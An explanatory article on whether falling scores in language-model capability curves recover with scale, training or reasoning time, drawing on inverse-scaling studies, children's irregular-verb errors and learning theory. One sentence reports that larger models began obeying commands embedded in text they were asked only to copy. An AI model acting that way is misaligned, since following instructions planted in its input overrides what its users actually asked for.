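# Forecasting whether dips in AI capability curves are temporary or lasting

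## What it means for a capability to dip, recover or stay down

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Its developers can make it larger, train it on more text, or let it reason for longer before it answers. On most tasks each of these changes raises its scores, but on some tasks the scores fall. Some scores later recover, much as children who already say "went" pass through a period of saying "goed". Others have not recovered over any range that researchers have tested. A forecaster who sees a score falling wants to know whether it will recover with the next model.

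One prompt in the Memo Trap task asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct last word is "heavy", but the familiar one is "fonder". Memo Trap was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. A model gets the item right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so blind guessing scores about 50%. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results for four sizes of PaLM, a family of Google models. The version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored 54.6%, the 8-billion version 33.5% and the 62-billion version 31.0%. The 540-billion version scored 40.2%, better than the two middle sizes but still worse than the smallest. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on the definition,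 and researchers have used different ones.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Developers first split their training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how bad the predictions are by averaging, over the text, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11.

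A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates this loss to scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

$$L(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ the number of training tokens, and the Greek letters are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. The constant $\epsilon$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. If $\iota$ were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term. No term can rise with scale, so the formula never predicts that loss will get worse as scale increases. Real loss curves follow it well only when developers tune their training settings carefully. In small models, Lourie and colleagues could not detect the law after trying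 four settings per model size, and needed 256 to fit it accurately.

A model can predict text well on average and still answer badly on a particular task. In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" almost always continues with "fonder". A model that has learned this predicts text better but does worse on Memo Trap. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, suspect in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that the problem is general, because predicting human writing differs from the tasks people give to models and may actively train the wrong behaviour for some of them.

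Performance on tasks improves smoothly less often than the smooth fall in loss would suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. The other 28 include noisy, trendless and suddenly improving curves as well as falling ones, so not all of them are dips. The shape of the curve also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in one group's models but climbed steadily in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

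Loss is still informative because models trained on the same data that reach equal loss tend to reach equal task scores, even when their sizes and designs differ. Lourie and colleagues base their 2026 method on this pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise found that the relation between loss on one body of text and loss on another depends mainly on the training data. Loss therefore locates a model fairly well on a task's capability curve (its performance plotted against scale, training time or thinking time), but does not show whether the curve is rising or falling at that point.

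### What the horizontal axis measures

From here on, a dip means a fall in performance on one task while the model improves overall. The kind of failure behind a dip depends on what the curve's horizontal axis measures.

A curve plotted against training data follows a single model as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight models of Pythia, an open family whose makers published snapshots from throughout training, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. Memo Trap scores fell as training went on, and fell faster in the larger models. The only change between a model's higher and lower scores was more training on the same collection of text. Michaelov and Bergen conclude only that a specific model can deteriorate. That limit is appropriate because any of the eight might have quirks that another model of the same size would lack.

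A curve that plots capability against parameter count compares separately trained models. The 1-billion and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models were each trained from scratch, so a lower score for the larger one doesn't mean that it lost an ability it once had. The models on a curve may also differ in more than size. The smallest PaLM was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the steepest part of the fall on Memo Trap coincides with an eightfold increase in parameters and an almost twentyfold increase in training data.

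Comparisons among released models are even less controlled, because models under one family name can differ in training data, in the component that processes images and in later fine-tuning. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models that take both images and text, from four families. A smaller model beat a larger one in the same family by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. Because of the differences within families, Saxena and colleagues decline to attribute these reversals to parameter count. Few of the reversals spanned a family's full size range, with the smallest model leading the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

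Each point on a size curve is the endpoint of one model's training curve. McKenzie and colleagues tracked a series of Anthropic models through training and found that Memo Trap scores improved in the small models but rose and then fell in the large ones. A researcher who tested only the finished models would see the large models' reduced scores but miss the earlier rise.

Dips that come with more thinking time are different because the model's parameters do not change. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions (an apple and an orange make how many fruits?) padded with irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, and about 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. Such a dip can be reversed by limiting the reasoning, without retraining the model. A task that dips on one axis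 also need not dip on another. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better with more thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once reasoning was switched on and then held level. Performance on the contest's tasks as a group mostly stayed flat or rose with more reasoning.

The last axis is successive releases, which is the hardest to extrapolate because a company may change anything between versions. In January 2026, when asked about GPT-5.2's writing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "screwed that up" and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, which reported the remarks, says Altman attributed the lapse to a choice to concentrate on technical skills. Recovery from such a dip depends on a company's priorities at least as much as on scale.

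A new release can also raise the average score while getting some questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a question a "negative flip". For example, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. A few negative flips are not a dip, since gains on other questions may outweigh them. The rate of negative flips also depends on how the request is worded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found many more with one standard prompt than with another in nearly all of six model families.

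### Names for the shapes

Inverse scaling means that task performance gets worse as scale grows. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then rises. In inverted-U scaling, it rises and then falls, which is hard to forecast because the early part of the curve looks like ordinary progress. McKenzie and colleagues saw inverted-U scaling on a task where models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved with scale until the models became good enough at following instructions to start obeying the embedded commands.

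These names record direction and leave out distance. A curve that regains a tenth of what it lost and a curve that ends far above its starting point are both U-shaped. Forecasting needs a finer division:

- A **transient dip** is one after which performance returns at least to its earlier level as the same axis is extended.
- In a **partial recovery**, performance turns upward again but stays below its earlier level in the range tested.
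- A **durable dip** shows no return within the range tested, and the label means nothing unless that range comes with it.

The PaLM results include an example of each. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome suggests the opposite. In Redefine, it must accept a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π standing for 462.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
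|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, standard prompt | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | Transient |
| Memo Trap, standard prompt | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | Partial recovery |
| Memo Trap, one solved example added | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 | Transient |
| Redefine, standard prompt | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Durable to 540B |

*Accuracy in per cent, by number of parameters, from Wei and colleagues.*

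Wei and colleagues classed Memo Trap as U-shaped, but McKenzie and colleagues objected that the larger PaLM models still did worse on it than the small one. Both descriptions are accurate. Wei and colleagues classed six tasks as U-shaped under the standard prompts, but by the definitions above, only two were transient dips and the other four were partial recoveries.

Even a full return to the starting score can reflect little skill. The smallest PaLM scored 54.6% on Memo Trap, which is close to guessing and so is weak evidence that it had any skill to lose. The larger models fell below chance because they had acquired a habit of finishing the famous line. A return to the starting level would show only that this habit no longer lowered their scores on balance.

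The third row of the table covers the same four networks as the second row, but the prompt is different, and this changes the label. Elicitation means the prompt, examples or reasoning allowance that a tester uses to draw a skill out of a model. When Wei and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering Memo Trap items, the curve changed shape again, with scores of 4.5, 77.1, 90.4 and 82.5. A label therefore applies to a task under a particular form of elicitation, which has to stay the same along the whole curve. If a tester improves the prompt only for the largest model, the resulting upturn is partly due to the better prompt.

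Which prompt to hold fixed depends on the purpose. Ordinary prompts are suitable for predicting what ordinary users will encounter, but measuring what the network can do requires looking for the best prompt at every size, because a poor one can make a skill look lost. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 28 points on average. It traced the gap to prompting, since requiring short answers reversed the ranking. Prompting does not explain every gap, however. When Saxena and colleagues re-ran their 375 cases with an instruction to reason step by step, the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, but a quarter of the cases persisted. Some of the other gaps closed only because the smaller models got worse, so those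 cases are not recoveries.

Some scores recover only in a model with different training. Modus Tollens tests a simple inference: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John has no dog; so John has no pet. In most of the model families that McKenzie and colleagues tested, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. Every correct answer in the set is "Yes", so a slight lean towards one word can produce either extreme. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether it belonged to the same series as GPT-3 and had no figure for its training computation, so its score doesn't establish that the GPT-3 dip was transient. On the definition above, that dip remains durable over the GPT-3 range. GPT-4's score shows that a language model can do the task and that some change between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was enough, but not that the change was scale. On Memo Trap, GPT-4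 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

### The asymmetry of evidence

A dip is transient if performance recovers at some larger scale. A single model can establish this, provided that it belongs on the same axis, was tested with the same prompt and did not score well by chance. Calling a dip permanent is a claim about every larger scale, including those nobody has reached, so no finite set of measurements can prove it. As the range of tested scales grows, a dip's label can change from durable to partial or transient but never back, because a later fall counts as a new dip. McKenzie and colleagues observed such falls on a task that requires copying a sentence with its mistakes intact, where one large model's score reversed direction several times during a single training run.

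An invented example shows how little a falling curve settles. Suppose that models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 60, 45 and 40. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of the size in billions, so that the three models sit at $x=0$, 1 and 2. Both of these formulas pass through all three scores exactly:

$$A(x)=60-20x+5x^{2} \qquad\qquad B(x)=37.5+22.5\cdot 3^{-x}$$

Under $A$ the score has already reached its lowest point and will rise, while under $B$ it will keep falling, more and more slowly, towards 37.5. Both formulas fit the three scores exactly, so those scores give no reason to prefer either. The researcher then tests a fourth model with 10,000 billion parameters, at $x=4$, where formula $A$ predicts 60 and formula $B$ predicts about 38.

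A score of 60 would show that the dip was transient. A score of 38 would rule out $A$, but not curves that turn upward later than $A$ does. The researcher could then write "durable up to 10,000 billion parameters", but would need a reason beyond the four scores to claim anything stronger.

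## Why children get worse at irregular verbs and then recover

Small children say "went", then for a time sometimes say "goed", and later return to "went". A parent who hears "goed" can predict recovery because almost every earlier child recovered. Forecasters of language models have no comparable record of completed dips, so they can't predict recovery on the same basis. An explanation of the children's dip might still help them, but psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what causes the decline and recovery, and even about how large the decline is.

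Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 are irregular. In the usual description, a child first learns irregular forms such as "went" and "came" one at a time and uses them correctly. The child then notices the pattern in "walked" and "played" and extends it to the exceptions, producing "goed" and "comed". Psychologists call this overregularization. Finally, the errors fade. Parents almost never say "goed", so children cannot have copied it, and the error is a sign that they have found a real regularity in English.

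The recovery is harder to explain. Correction is unlikely to be the cause, because parents seldom correct these errors. In *Overregularization*, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) describe a boy called Abe who told his father he had "writed on" a piece of paper. His father agreed and asked whether there was any other paper. Another child reported that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits, and kept saying "holded" when an adult asked three questions about it, two of which contained "held".

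### How large the dip is

Few early studies counted children's correct forms as well as their errors. In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and five colleagues counted both in 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the recorded speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%. Children kept using the correct forms alongside the errors, which continued at a roughly constant low rate from age two into the school years.

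An earlier report on the project, by Marcus and colleagues, defines the rate:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{overregularized forms}}{\text{overregularized forms}+\text{correct irregular forms}}$$

This fraction excludes verbs that the child leaves bare, as in "Yesterday I go". Marcus and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know which past-tense form a child chooses after deciding to use one. The exclusion is reasonable, but it also helps produce the U shape.

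A low average can conceal a short, severe dip. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% of forms wrong for one month would average 3.3%. To check for this, Marcus and colleagues plotted four children's error rates month by month. The highest monthly rate was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe, who overregularized far more than the other children in the study.

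Because the error rate is so low, it is also unclear whether children get worse at all. A child with a steady error rate of 2% might produce dozens of correct forms before the first error by chance. If the error rate is a constant $p$, the chance that the first $n$ forms are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error, and his overall error rate was 1.8%, so the chance of such a run was about 0.0006. For Sarah, with 253 correct forms and a rate of 3.1%, it was about 0.0004. Eve made her first error after only eight correct forms, about as expected from her overall rate. Her record and those of two other children had too little data to show a change.

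The calculation treats each utterance as independent, but children repeat themselves. If the children had said every form three times in a row, the probabilities would rise to about 0.08 for Adam and 0.07 for Sarah. The statistical evidence for a real decline therefore comes from two children, and it depends on independence more than Marcus and colleagues acknowledge.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, accepts that the average error rates are low but argues that they would be low even if children went through spells of frequent error. Adam's recordings cover about 45 minutes a week. If he talked for 40 hours a week, they contain about a fiftieth of his speech. Maratsos supposes that a child who has just learned "saw" must hear it 50 times before giving up "seed". The child uses the two forms equally often at first and moves steadily towards "saw", so the error rate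 averages 25% during this spell. Suppose, for illustration, that the child hears "saw" 25 times a week and uses the past tense of "see" equally often. The spell lasts two weeks, and the recordings include about one of the child's 50 uses. Over a record of 150 weeks, the true error rate for the verb is about 0.3%.

Pooling all the verbs together hides more. Abe's recordings contain 280 past-tense uses of "say" with three errors, and 73 of "come" with 54 errors, so "say" counts almost four times as heavily in his average. Maratsos separated the verbs by how often they appeared. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, report his result for Adam, which was 3.6% over all verbs but 54% over the 22 verbs that appeared fewer than ten times. (The overall figure is twice the earlier 1.8% because Maratsos left out "be"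 and verbs such as "put", whose past and present forms look the same.)

Marcus and colleagues had set such rare verbs aside because a single utterance can move a verb's error rate from 0% to 100%. Maratsos replies that an average over 22 verbs is steadier than the rate for any one of them, and that Adam still often made errors on a verb after he had used its irregular form correctly. But none of those verbs appears more than six times, so the 54% average comes from at most 132 utterances.

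Sparse recordings were not enough to settle the question, so Maslen and colleagues studied 330 hours of one boy, Brian, talking with his mother between the ages of two and almost four. For most of that time, the recordings captured about 8–10% of his speech. Brian's overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one group of recordings shortly before his third birthday. Before his first "goed", the recordings contain 21 correct uses of "went" by Brian and 1,040 by his mother. He then made errors on "go" for about two months. About a month in, he got three of four uses wrong, and by the end only one of fifteen. His errors on "come" lasted almost a year.

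Brian is only one child, but his recordings were dense enough to catch a brief, deep dip, and they showed one. Most likely, the average dip is shallow for most children, while particular verbs dip much more deeply. An average over many items, such as the overall score on a large test, can hide deep dips in the same way.

Only "go" had clearly recovered from a high error rate by the time Brian's recordings ended. Six other verbs, including "come", "eat" and "fall", had shown little sign of recovery. In the terms used for language models, those dips were durable up to age four. Brian's recordings alone would not justify forecasting recovery, but data from older speakers do. *Why do children say “breaked”?* (Marcus, 1996) gives error rates of 4.2% for preschool children, 2.5% for first graders and 1% for fourth graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

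The testing method also affects how deep the dip looks. Some experimenters say a sentence such as "This is a girl who knows how to swing" and ask the child to finish another about what she did yesterday. When Abe's father, Stan Kuczaj, ran such an experiment, children aged three and four overregularized 29% of the time, those aged five and six 49%, and those aged seven and eight 1%. Marcus and colleagues suspect that hearing "swing" makes "swinged" easier to produce. To check this in Abe's everyday speech, they compared his correct and incorrect uses of the same verb within the same recording session. An adult had just used the verb's basic form before 10.4% of his errors but only 4.4% of his correct forms. Prompts therefore affect children's measured curves, as they do those of language models.

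### Memory plus a rule

Marcus and his colleagues explain the errors with two processes, one that stores irregular forms and one that applies a rule. A child who wants the past tense of "sing" first searches memory for a stored form. If the child finds "sang", the child says it and does not apply the rule, which psychologists call blocking. Otherwise, the child adds "-ed" and says "singed". Adults do the same with rare verbs, and many say "strived" because they can't recall "strove". Children fail more often because they have heard each irregular form fewer times.

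Very young children have not yet learned the rule of adding "-ed", so when they can't remember an irregular past tense they leave the verb unchanged and say "I sing yesterday". On this account, errors such as "singed" should begin when children start reliably adding "-ed" to regular verbs, and Marcus reports that they do. Adam added the regular ending in 8% of the places that needed it before he began making these errors, and in 73% during the period when he made them. Sarah's rate rose from 44% to 85%, and Eve's from 11% to 66%.

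An invented example shows what this does to a child's score. Let $m$ be the probability that the child retrieves "went" from memory, and $r$ the probability that the child applies the rule after retrieval fails. On the remaining occasions the child says "go". Among the forms that carry any past-tense marking, the share that are correct is

$$s=\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,r}$$

| $m$ | $r$ | "went" | "goed" | "go" | Share correct among marked forms |
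|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

*Invented figures: what the child says on 100 occasions that call for "went".*

The last column falls from 1.00 to 0.89 and then climbs back, forming the familiar U. The "went" column rises throughout because the child's memory improves at every step. The score dips because the child used to say "go" when memory failed, which was not scored, and now says "goed", which counts as an error. The initial score of 1.00 excluded the 40 occasions on which the child failed.

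The formula also shows when the score will turn. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{1-s}{s}=r\cdot\frac{1-m}{m}$$

The left side is the number of errors for each correct form. This ratio rises when $r$ grows by a larger factor than $m/(1-m)$, the odds of successful retrieval. Between the second and third rows, $r$ doubles but the odds go from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, so the score rises slightly. Once $r$ reaches 1, its maximum, any further improvement in memory raises the score. If memory stopped improving at 0.90, the score would stay at 0.90 indefinitely.

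This example weakens one argument that children truly regress. Adam overregularized 23 verbs, 15 of which he had earlier used correctly at least once, and Marcus and colleagues take this as evidence of a real decline. But in the first row of the table, a child whose memory works only 60% of the time also says "went" before ever saying "goed", so earlier correct use does not show that the child could once produce the form reliably. A researcher would have to count the bare verbs as well to find that out.

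On the memory-and-rule account, children need only keep hearing and using the irregular forms to recover. They don't have to unlearn the rule or find out that "goed" is wrong. They should therefore make fewer errors on verbs their parents use often. The correlation between parents' use of a verb and the child's error rate was negative for 18 of 19 children, and averaged −0.34.

Long error periods are harder for this account to explain. Brian kept saying "goed" after hearing "went" more than a thousand times in the recordings alone, and perhaps ten times as often in all. Ten of his eleven errors on "drive" were "droved", which he must have formed by retrieving "drove". Maslen and colleagues ask why he then added "-ed" if retrieval blocks the rule.

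Abe is a further problem, because a boy who made errors so often should have had a poor memory for words. By Maratsos's account, he scored high on vocabulary, spoke fluently, and supplied past-tense endings more consistently than Adam or Sarah. He also began using many regular past tenses as early as irregular ones, while the other two used irregular forms for months before they picked up the regular pattern. Abe's deeper dip seems to have come from learning the general pattern early.

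Maratsos prefers a competition account, in which the child at first accepts both "goed" and "went". Each time the child hears "went", its advantage grows, until "goed" drops out. Recovery again depends on hearing correct forms, but it can take hundreds of them. He concedes that defenders of blocking could say retrieval takes just as long to become reliable. The two accounts would then predict the same error rates, and recordings could not show which is right.

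### A model that finds the rule for itself

Blocking doesn't explain where the rule comes from or why memory should take priority over it. Taatgen and Anderson (2002), in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, built a computer model that learns the rule and comes to favour memory without being programmed to do either. It uses ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought. The model receives two past-tense forms as input for every one it produces. Its 478 verbs appear as often as they do in real English, and it gets no feedback on whether its own forms are right.

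At the start, the model can try to retrieve a past tense from memory, leave the verb unchanged, or copy the pattern of another verb it has stored. Copying is slow and usually unhelpful, because the easiest verbs to retrieve are common ones, which are mostly irregular. Occasionally, though, the model copies a regular verb, such as "worked". In the second simulated month, after enough practice, it combines those steps into a single rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. By about the fourth month, it chooses this rule over leaving a verb unchanged.

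Whether retrieval succeeds depends on how often and how recently the model has met the form. The activation of a stored form at time $t$ is

$$B(t)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}(t-t_j)^{-d}$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the times of its earlier uses and $d$ sets how quickly memories fade. With $d=0.5$, chosen here for illustration, a form used one, four and nine days ago has an activation of $\log(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)\approx 0.61$. A form used once, 25 days ago, has $\log(0.2)\approx -1.61$. If the threshold for retrieval lay at zero, and leaving aside the random noise that the model adds, it would recall the first form and regularize the second.

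Retrieval continues to take priority over the rule because fitting an ending onto a stem takes a little extra time, and the model selects whichever method has worked best for the least effort. Recovery therefore comes from accumulated exposure. The model also stores its own mistakes, but all its outside input is correct, so the correct forms eventually become more active than the incorrect ones.

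Researchers usually leave out bare verbs when they plot children's errors, and plotted this way, the model's curve is a clear U. When Taatgen and Anderson plotted all its responses, accuracy showed "hardly any U-curve at all", because errors such as "break" for "broke" had turned into errors such as "breaked", as in the $m$ and $r$ example. The model's regular verbs improved sharply just as its irregular ones appeared to decline. The model made more errors when it was given fewer examples, which may be one reason why children differ. However, it recovers faster than real children. Adam and Sarah showed no reduction in errors up to age five, when their recordings end.

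### One network and no rule

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a system with no separate rule could also overregularize. They trained a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, to produce the sounds of a verb's past tense from the sounds of its basic form. When the output was wrong, training adjusted the connections slightly to bring it closer to the correct answer.

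Regular and irregular verbs share the network's connections, which causes both the dip and the recovery. When the network has only a few verbs to learn, it can fit each one separately, including the exceptions. Once it has to learn many regular verbs, most adjustments strengthen the connections that produce "-ed", and this also changes its output for verbs that sound similar. After learning "glow" and "glowed", the network may turn "grow" into "growed". With further training, it finds connection strengths that suit both the pattern and its exceptions. To recover, it has to keep seeing the exceptions often enough, because networks can lose what they are no longer trained on. Taatgen and Anderson note that designers of such models often had to make rare verbs artificially common for this reason.

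Rumelhart and McClelland's network got worse at irregular verbs after its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420. Critics objected that children experience no such jump, and recordings of children's speech support them. *Overregularization in language acquisition* reports no link between overregularization and increases in the number or share of regular verbs in the children's speech and vocabulary or in their parents' speech. Marcus adds that the share of regular verbs in the children's vocabulary grew more slowly during the error period than before it.

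The objection is stronger against the 1986 simulation than against the idea behind it. In 1993 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network on 20 verbs until it got them all right, then added others gradually. Its performance on irregular verbs began to fall at about 100 verbs, started to recover at about 200 and was perfect again at 300. But Taatgen and Anderson point out that the network got worse at regular verbs at the same time, while children get better at them. It also did not generalise until regular verbs made up more than half of its vocabulary, although only 25–30% of the verbs in actual speech are regular.

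English plurals offer another test of whether the number of regular words drives the errors, because irregular nouns are much rarer than irregular verbs. Brian's recordings contain 899 regular nouns and 19 irregular ones, against 171 regular verbs and 52 irregular ones. If it does, plurals such as "mans" and "foots" should appear earlier or more often than errors like "goed". Marcus had found no meaningful difference in individual children's overall rates. In the denser recordings, Maslen and colleagues found that Brian's plural errors began three months before his verb errors and were more frequent at first, but verb errors later became more frequent. An average over the whole period would have hidden this change. The result favours the network account, though it again comes from one boy.

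German plurals are evidence against that account. Fewer than 10% of German nouns take the plural "-s", yet speakers add it to names and borrowed words as though it were the default, and German children wrongly add it to other nouns. Some researchers dispute that German has a default plural. When Taatgen and Anderson made regular verbs similarly rare in their model, it still learned the rule, only slightly later.

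Timothy Rogers, David Rakison and James McClelland argued in 2004 that networks of the same general type could account for U-shaped curves in other areas of development. They proposed that a network first extends what it learns about things that usually go together to the unusual cases, then separates those cases again with further experience. If they are right, the dip in verbs doesn't require special machinery for language, and any learner that shares resources between a pattern and its exceptions could show a similar dip. Researchers can test this more directly in modern networks trained on rules and exceptions, because they can inspect the connections.

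### The same lesson with opposite effects

Most of this evidence comes from observing children or running simulations, which makes it hard to separate causes that change together as a child grows. In *Error and expectation in language learning*, Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013) instead ran an experiment. They gave children practice through a memory test on items with regular plural names, then measured their irregular plurals. The practice contributed to fewer errors such as "mouses" in six-year-olds but more in four-year-olds.

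*Error and expectation in language learning* explains the recovery through prediction error, the difference between what a learner expects and what happens. A child who sees several mice may expect to hear "mouses". Each time the child doesn't hear it, the expectation weakens slightly, so the child can learn from the word's absence without being corrected. An earlier conference version of the paper used a model of this process to make the surprising prediction that, at the right point in learning, regular plurals alone could reduce errors on irregular ones.

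A simple memory-and-rule account does not obviously predict this result, since practising "dogs" doesn't strengthen the memory of "mice". In the simplest version of a shared network, more regular examples should pull "mice" towards "mouses" at any age. In the prediction-error model, the effect of practice reverses as children learn more about which words go with which things. Four-year-olds who are still learning the general pattern overextend it further, while six-year-olds have learned enough for the same practice to help them tell the exceptions apart.

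Ramscar and colleagues conclude that the mix of words children hear both causes and ends the errors. If so, recovery depends on more of the same experience and on the stage the learner has reached. This complicates forecasting, because even if added training makes a skill worse in an experiment, further training might not keep making it worse. However, the researchers studied plurals at two ages, so they did not show that every verb error disappears this way.

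### Other skills that children lose and regain

Irregular verbs are the best-known example of a U-shaped curve in childhood, but psychologists have reported many others. Bever (1982), in *Regressions in Mental Development*, recalls an experiment that he and Jacques Mehler began in 1966. They showed children two rows of sweets or clay balls, one with more items than the other, and then spread out the row with fewer items until it was longer. Two-year-olds almost always chose the row with more items, four-year-olds systematically chose the longer row, and six-year-olds were right again.

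Bever and Mehler at first suspected that the experimenter had influenced the children, so they had their research assistant run a new experiment without telling her the first results. She found the same pattern, and other researchers later replicated it. Bever and Mehler thought four-year-olds had picked up a shortcut, "if something looks bigger it has more", which saves time and is usually right. Older children recover because they master numbers. The shortcut causes errors in the same way as a language model's habit of finishing "absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder".

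Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013), in *U-Shaped Development*, describe a case in which the skill never went away. Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, but these disappear at about two months and return towards the end of the first year. Esther Thelen and Beverly Ulrich suspected that the babies' legs were getting heavier faster than they were getting stronger. Babies who had stopped stepping began again when the researchers put them in water, which supported their weight. Weight and strength both rose steadily, but their combined effect was that stepping declined and then recovered. Recovery depended on strength catching up, and the test in water revealed the skill before that happened.

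Pauls and colleagues also explain why some psychologists remain sceptical about such curves. Testing children once a year may show a different shape from testing them every month or every day, so an apparent U may be an artefact of the schedule. Equal scores at different ages may also reflect different skills, because a task that requires a baby only to tell two things apart may require an older child to learn something complicated.

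Other habits of test design hide real U-curves. Designers usually assume scores should rise with age and often discard questions on which older children do worse. Pauls and colleagues therefore think such curves are more common than the published literature suggests. A real U-curve also makes individual scores hard to interpret. In one study of how accurately children aim, children aged four and a half, five and a half and eight and a half reached the same level, so no one could tell from the score alone whether a child was about to get worse or had already recovered.

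Marcovitch and Lewkowicz (2004), in *U-Shaped Functions*, argue that regressions are a hallmark of development rather than mainly artefacts. In their view, development often has to pass through a disorganised phase before its parts work together in a new way. They still class overregularization as U-shaped despite the 2.5% error rate, because children make more such errors than they did earlier. Their article is a commentary with no new measurements. They give an evolutionary argument for why temporary losses might be tolerable, but they don't show that any particular loss is temporary. Learning theorists have used proofs to try to settle whether some learners must get worse before they can succeed.

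Recovery is also overrepresented in the childhood record because researchers mostly study skills that adults have, such as talking, counting and walking. They would rarely include a skill that vanished for good. Marcovitch and Lewkowicz mention one that seems to have vanished. Newborns spontaneously treat a light and a sound of matching intensity as equivalent, and adults do not.

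## What learning theory guarantees about getting worse

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of how a child might learn a language just by hearing it. Later theorists used the model to ask whether learning some languages requires getting them right, then wrong, then right again. *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, by Carlucci and Case, reviews proofs that this is necessary for some kinds of learning but not for others. A separate branch of theory studies programs that learn from random samples, some of which get worse with more data and provably never recover.

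### Learning a language in the limit

In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences, and a grammar is a program that generates exactly those sentences. The learner is a program that receives a text, an endless sequence containing every sentence of the language and nothing else, in any order and with any repetitions. After each sentence, the learner outputs a grammar, called its conjecture. It succeeds in the limit if, on every text for the language, all its conjectures are correct from some point onwards, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. A program that always outputs the same grammar learns one language, so theorists ask which collections of languages a single learner can learn.

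A learner makes a U-shape when it outputs a correct conjecture, abandons it for a wrong one and later returns to a correct one. In an invented example, numbers stand for sentences, and the language is either {2, 4} or all the even numbers. One learner starts by conjecturing all the even numbers, switches to {2, 4} after ten sentences that are all 2s and 4s, and switches back when it sees a 6. If the language is all the even numbers and the first 6 appears after the switch to {2, 4}, the learner makes a U-shape. A more cautious learner would conjecture {2, 4} until another number appeared and then switch to all the even numbers, so it would never abandon a correct conjecture.

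Whether caution always works depends on what counts as success. In explanatory learning, Gold's original version, the learner must eventually settle on one grammar and keep it. Any collection of languages that a program can learn in this way can also be learned without U-shapes, so forbidding them costs nothing. (Forbidding a return to any abandoned conjecture, right or wrong, does make some collections unlearnable.)

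In behaviourally correct learning, the learner may keep changing its grammar forever, as long as every grammar after some point generates the right language. This freedom is useful because different grammars can generate the same language, and no program can decide in general whether two grammars do. It makes more collections of languages learnable, but a learner can learn some of them only by making U-shapes.

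The proof uses a trap that makes a learner abandon a correct conjecture and later return to it. Suppose a learner reads a short list of sentences and conjectures a larger language that contains them, but the list is also the whole of another language the learner has to master. If the text keeps repeating the listed sentences, the learner must eventually conjecture the smaller language. If the text then continues with the rest of the larger language, the learner has to return to the larger one. In the example with even numbers, the cautious learner avoided the trap by starting with the smaller language. The full proof constructs a learnable collection of languages in which no successful learner can avoid every such trap.

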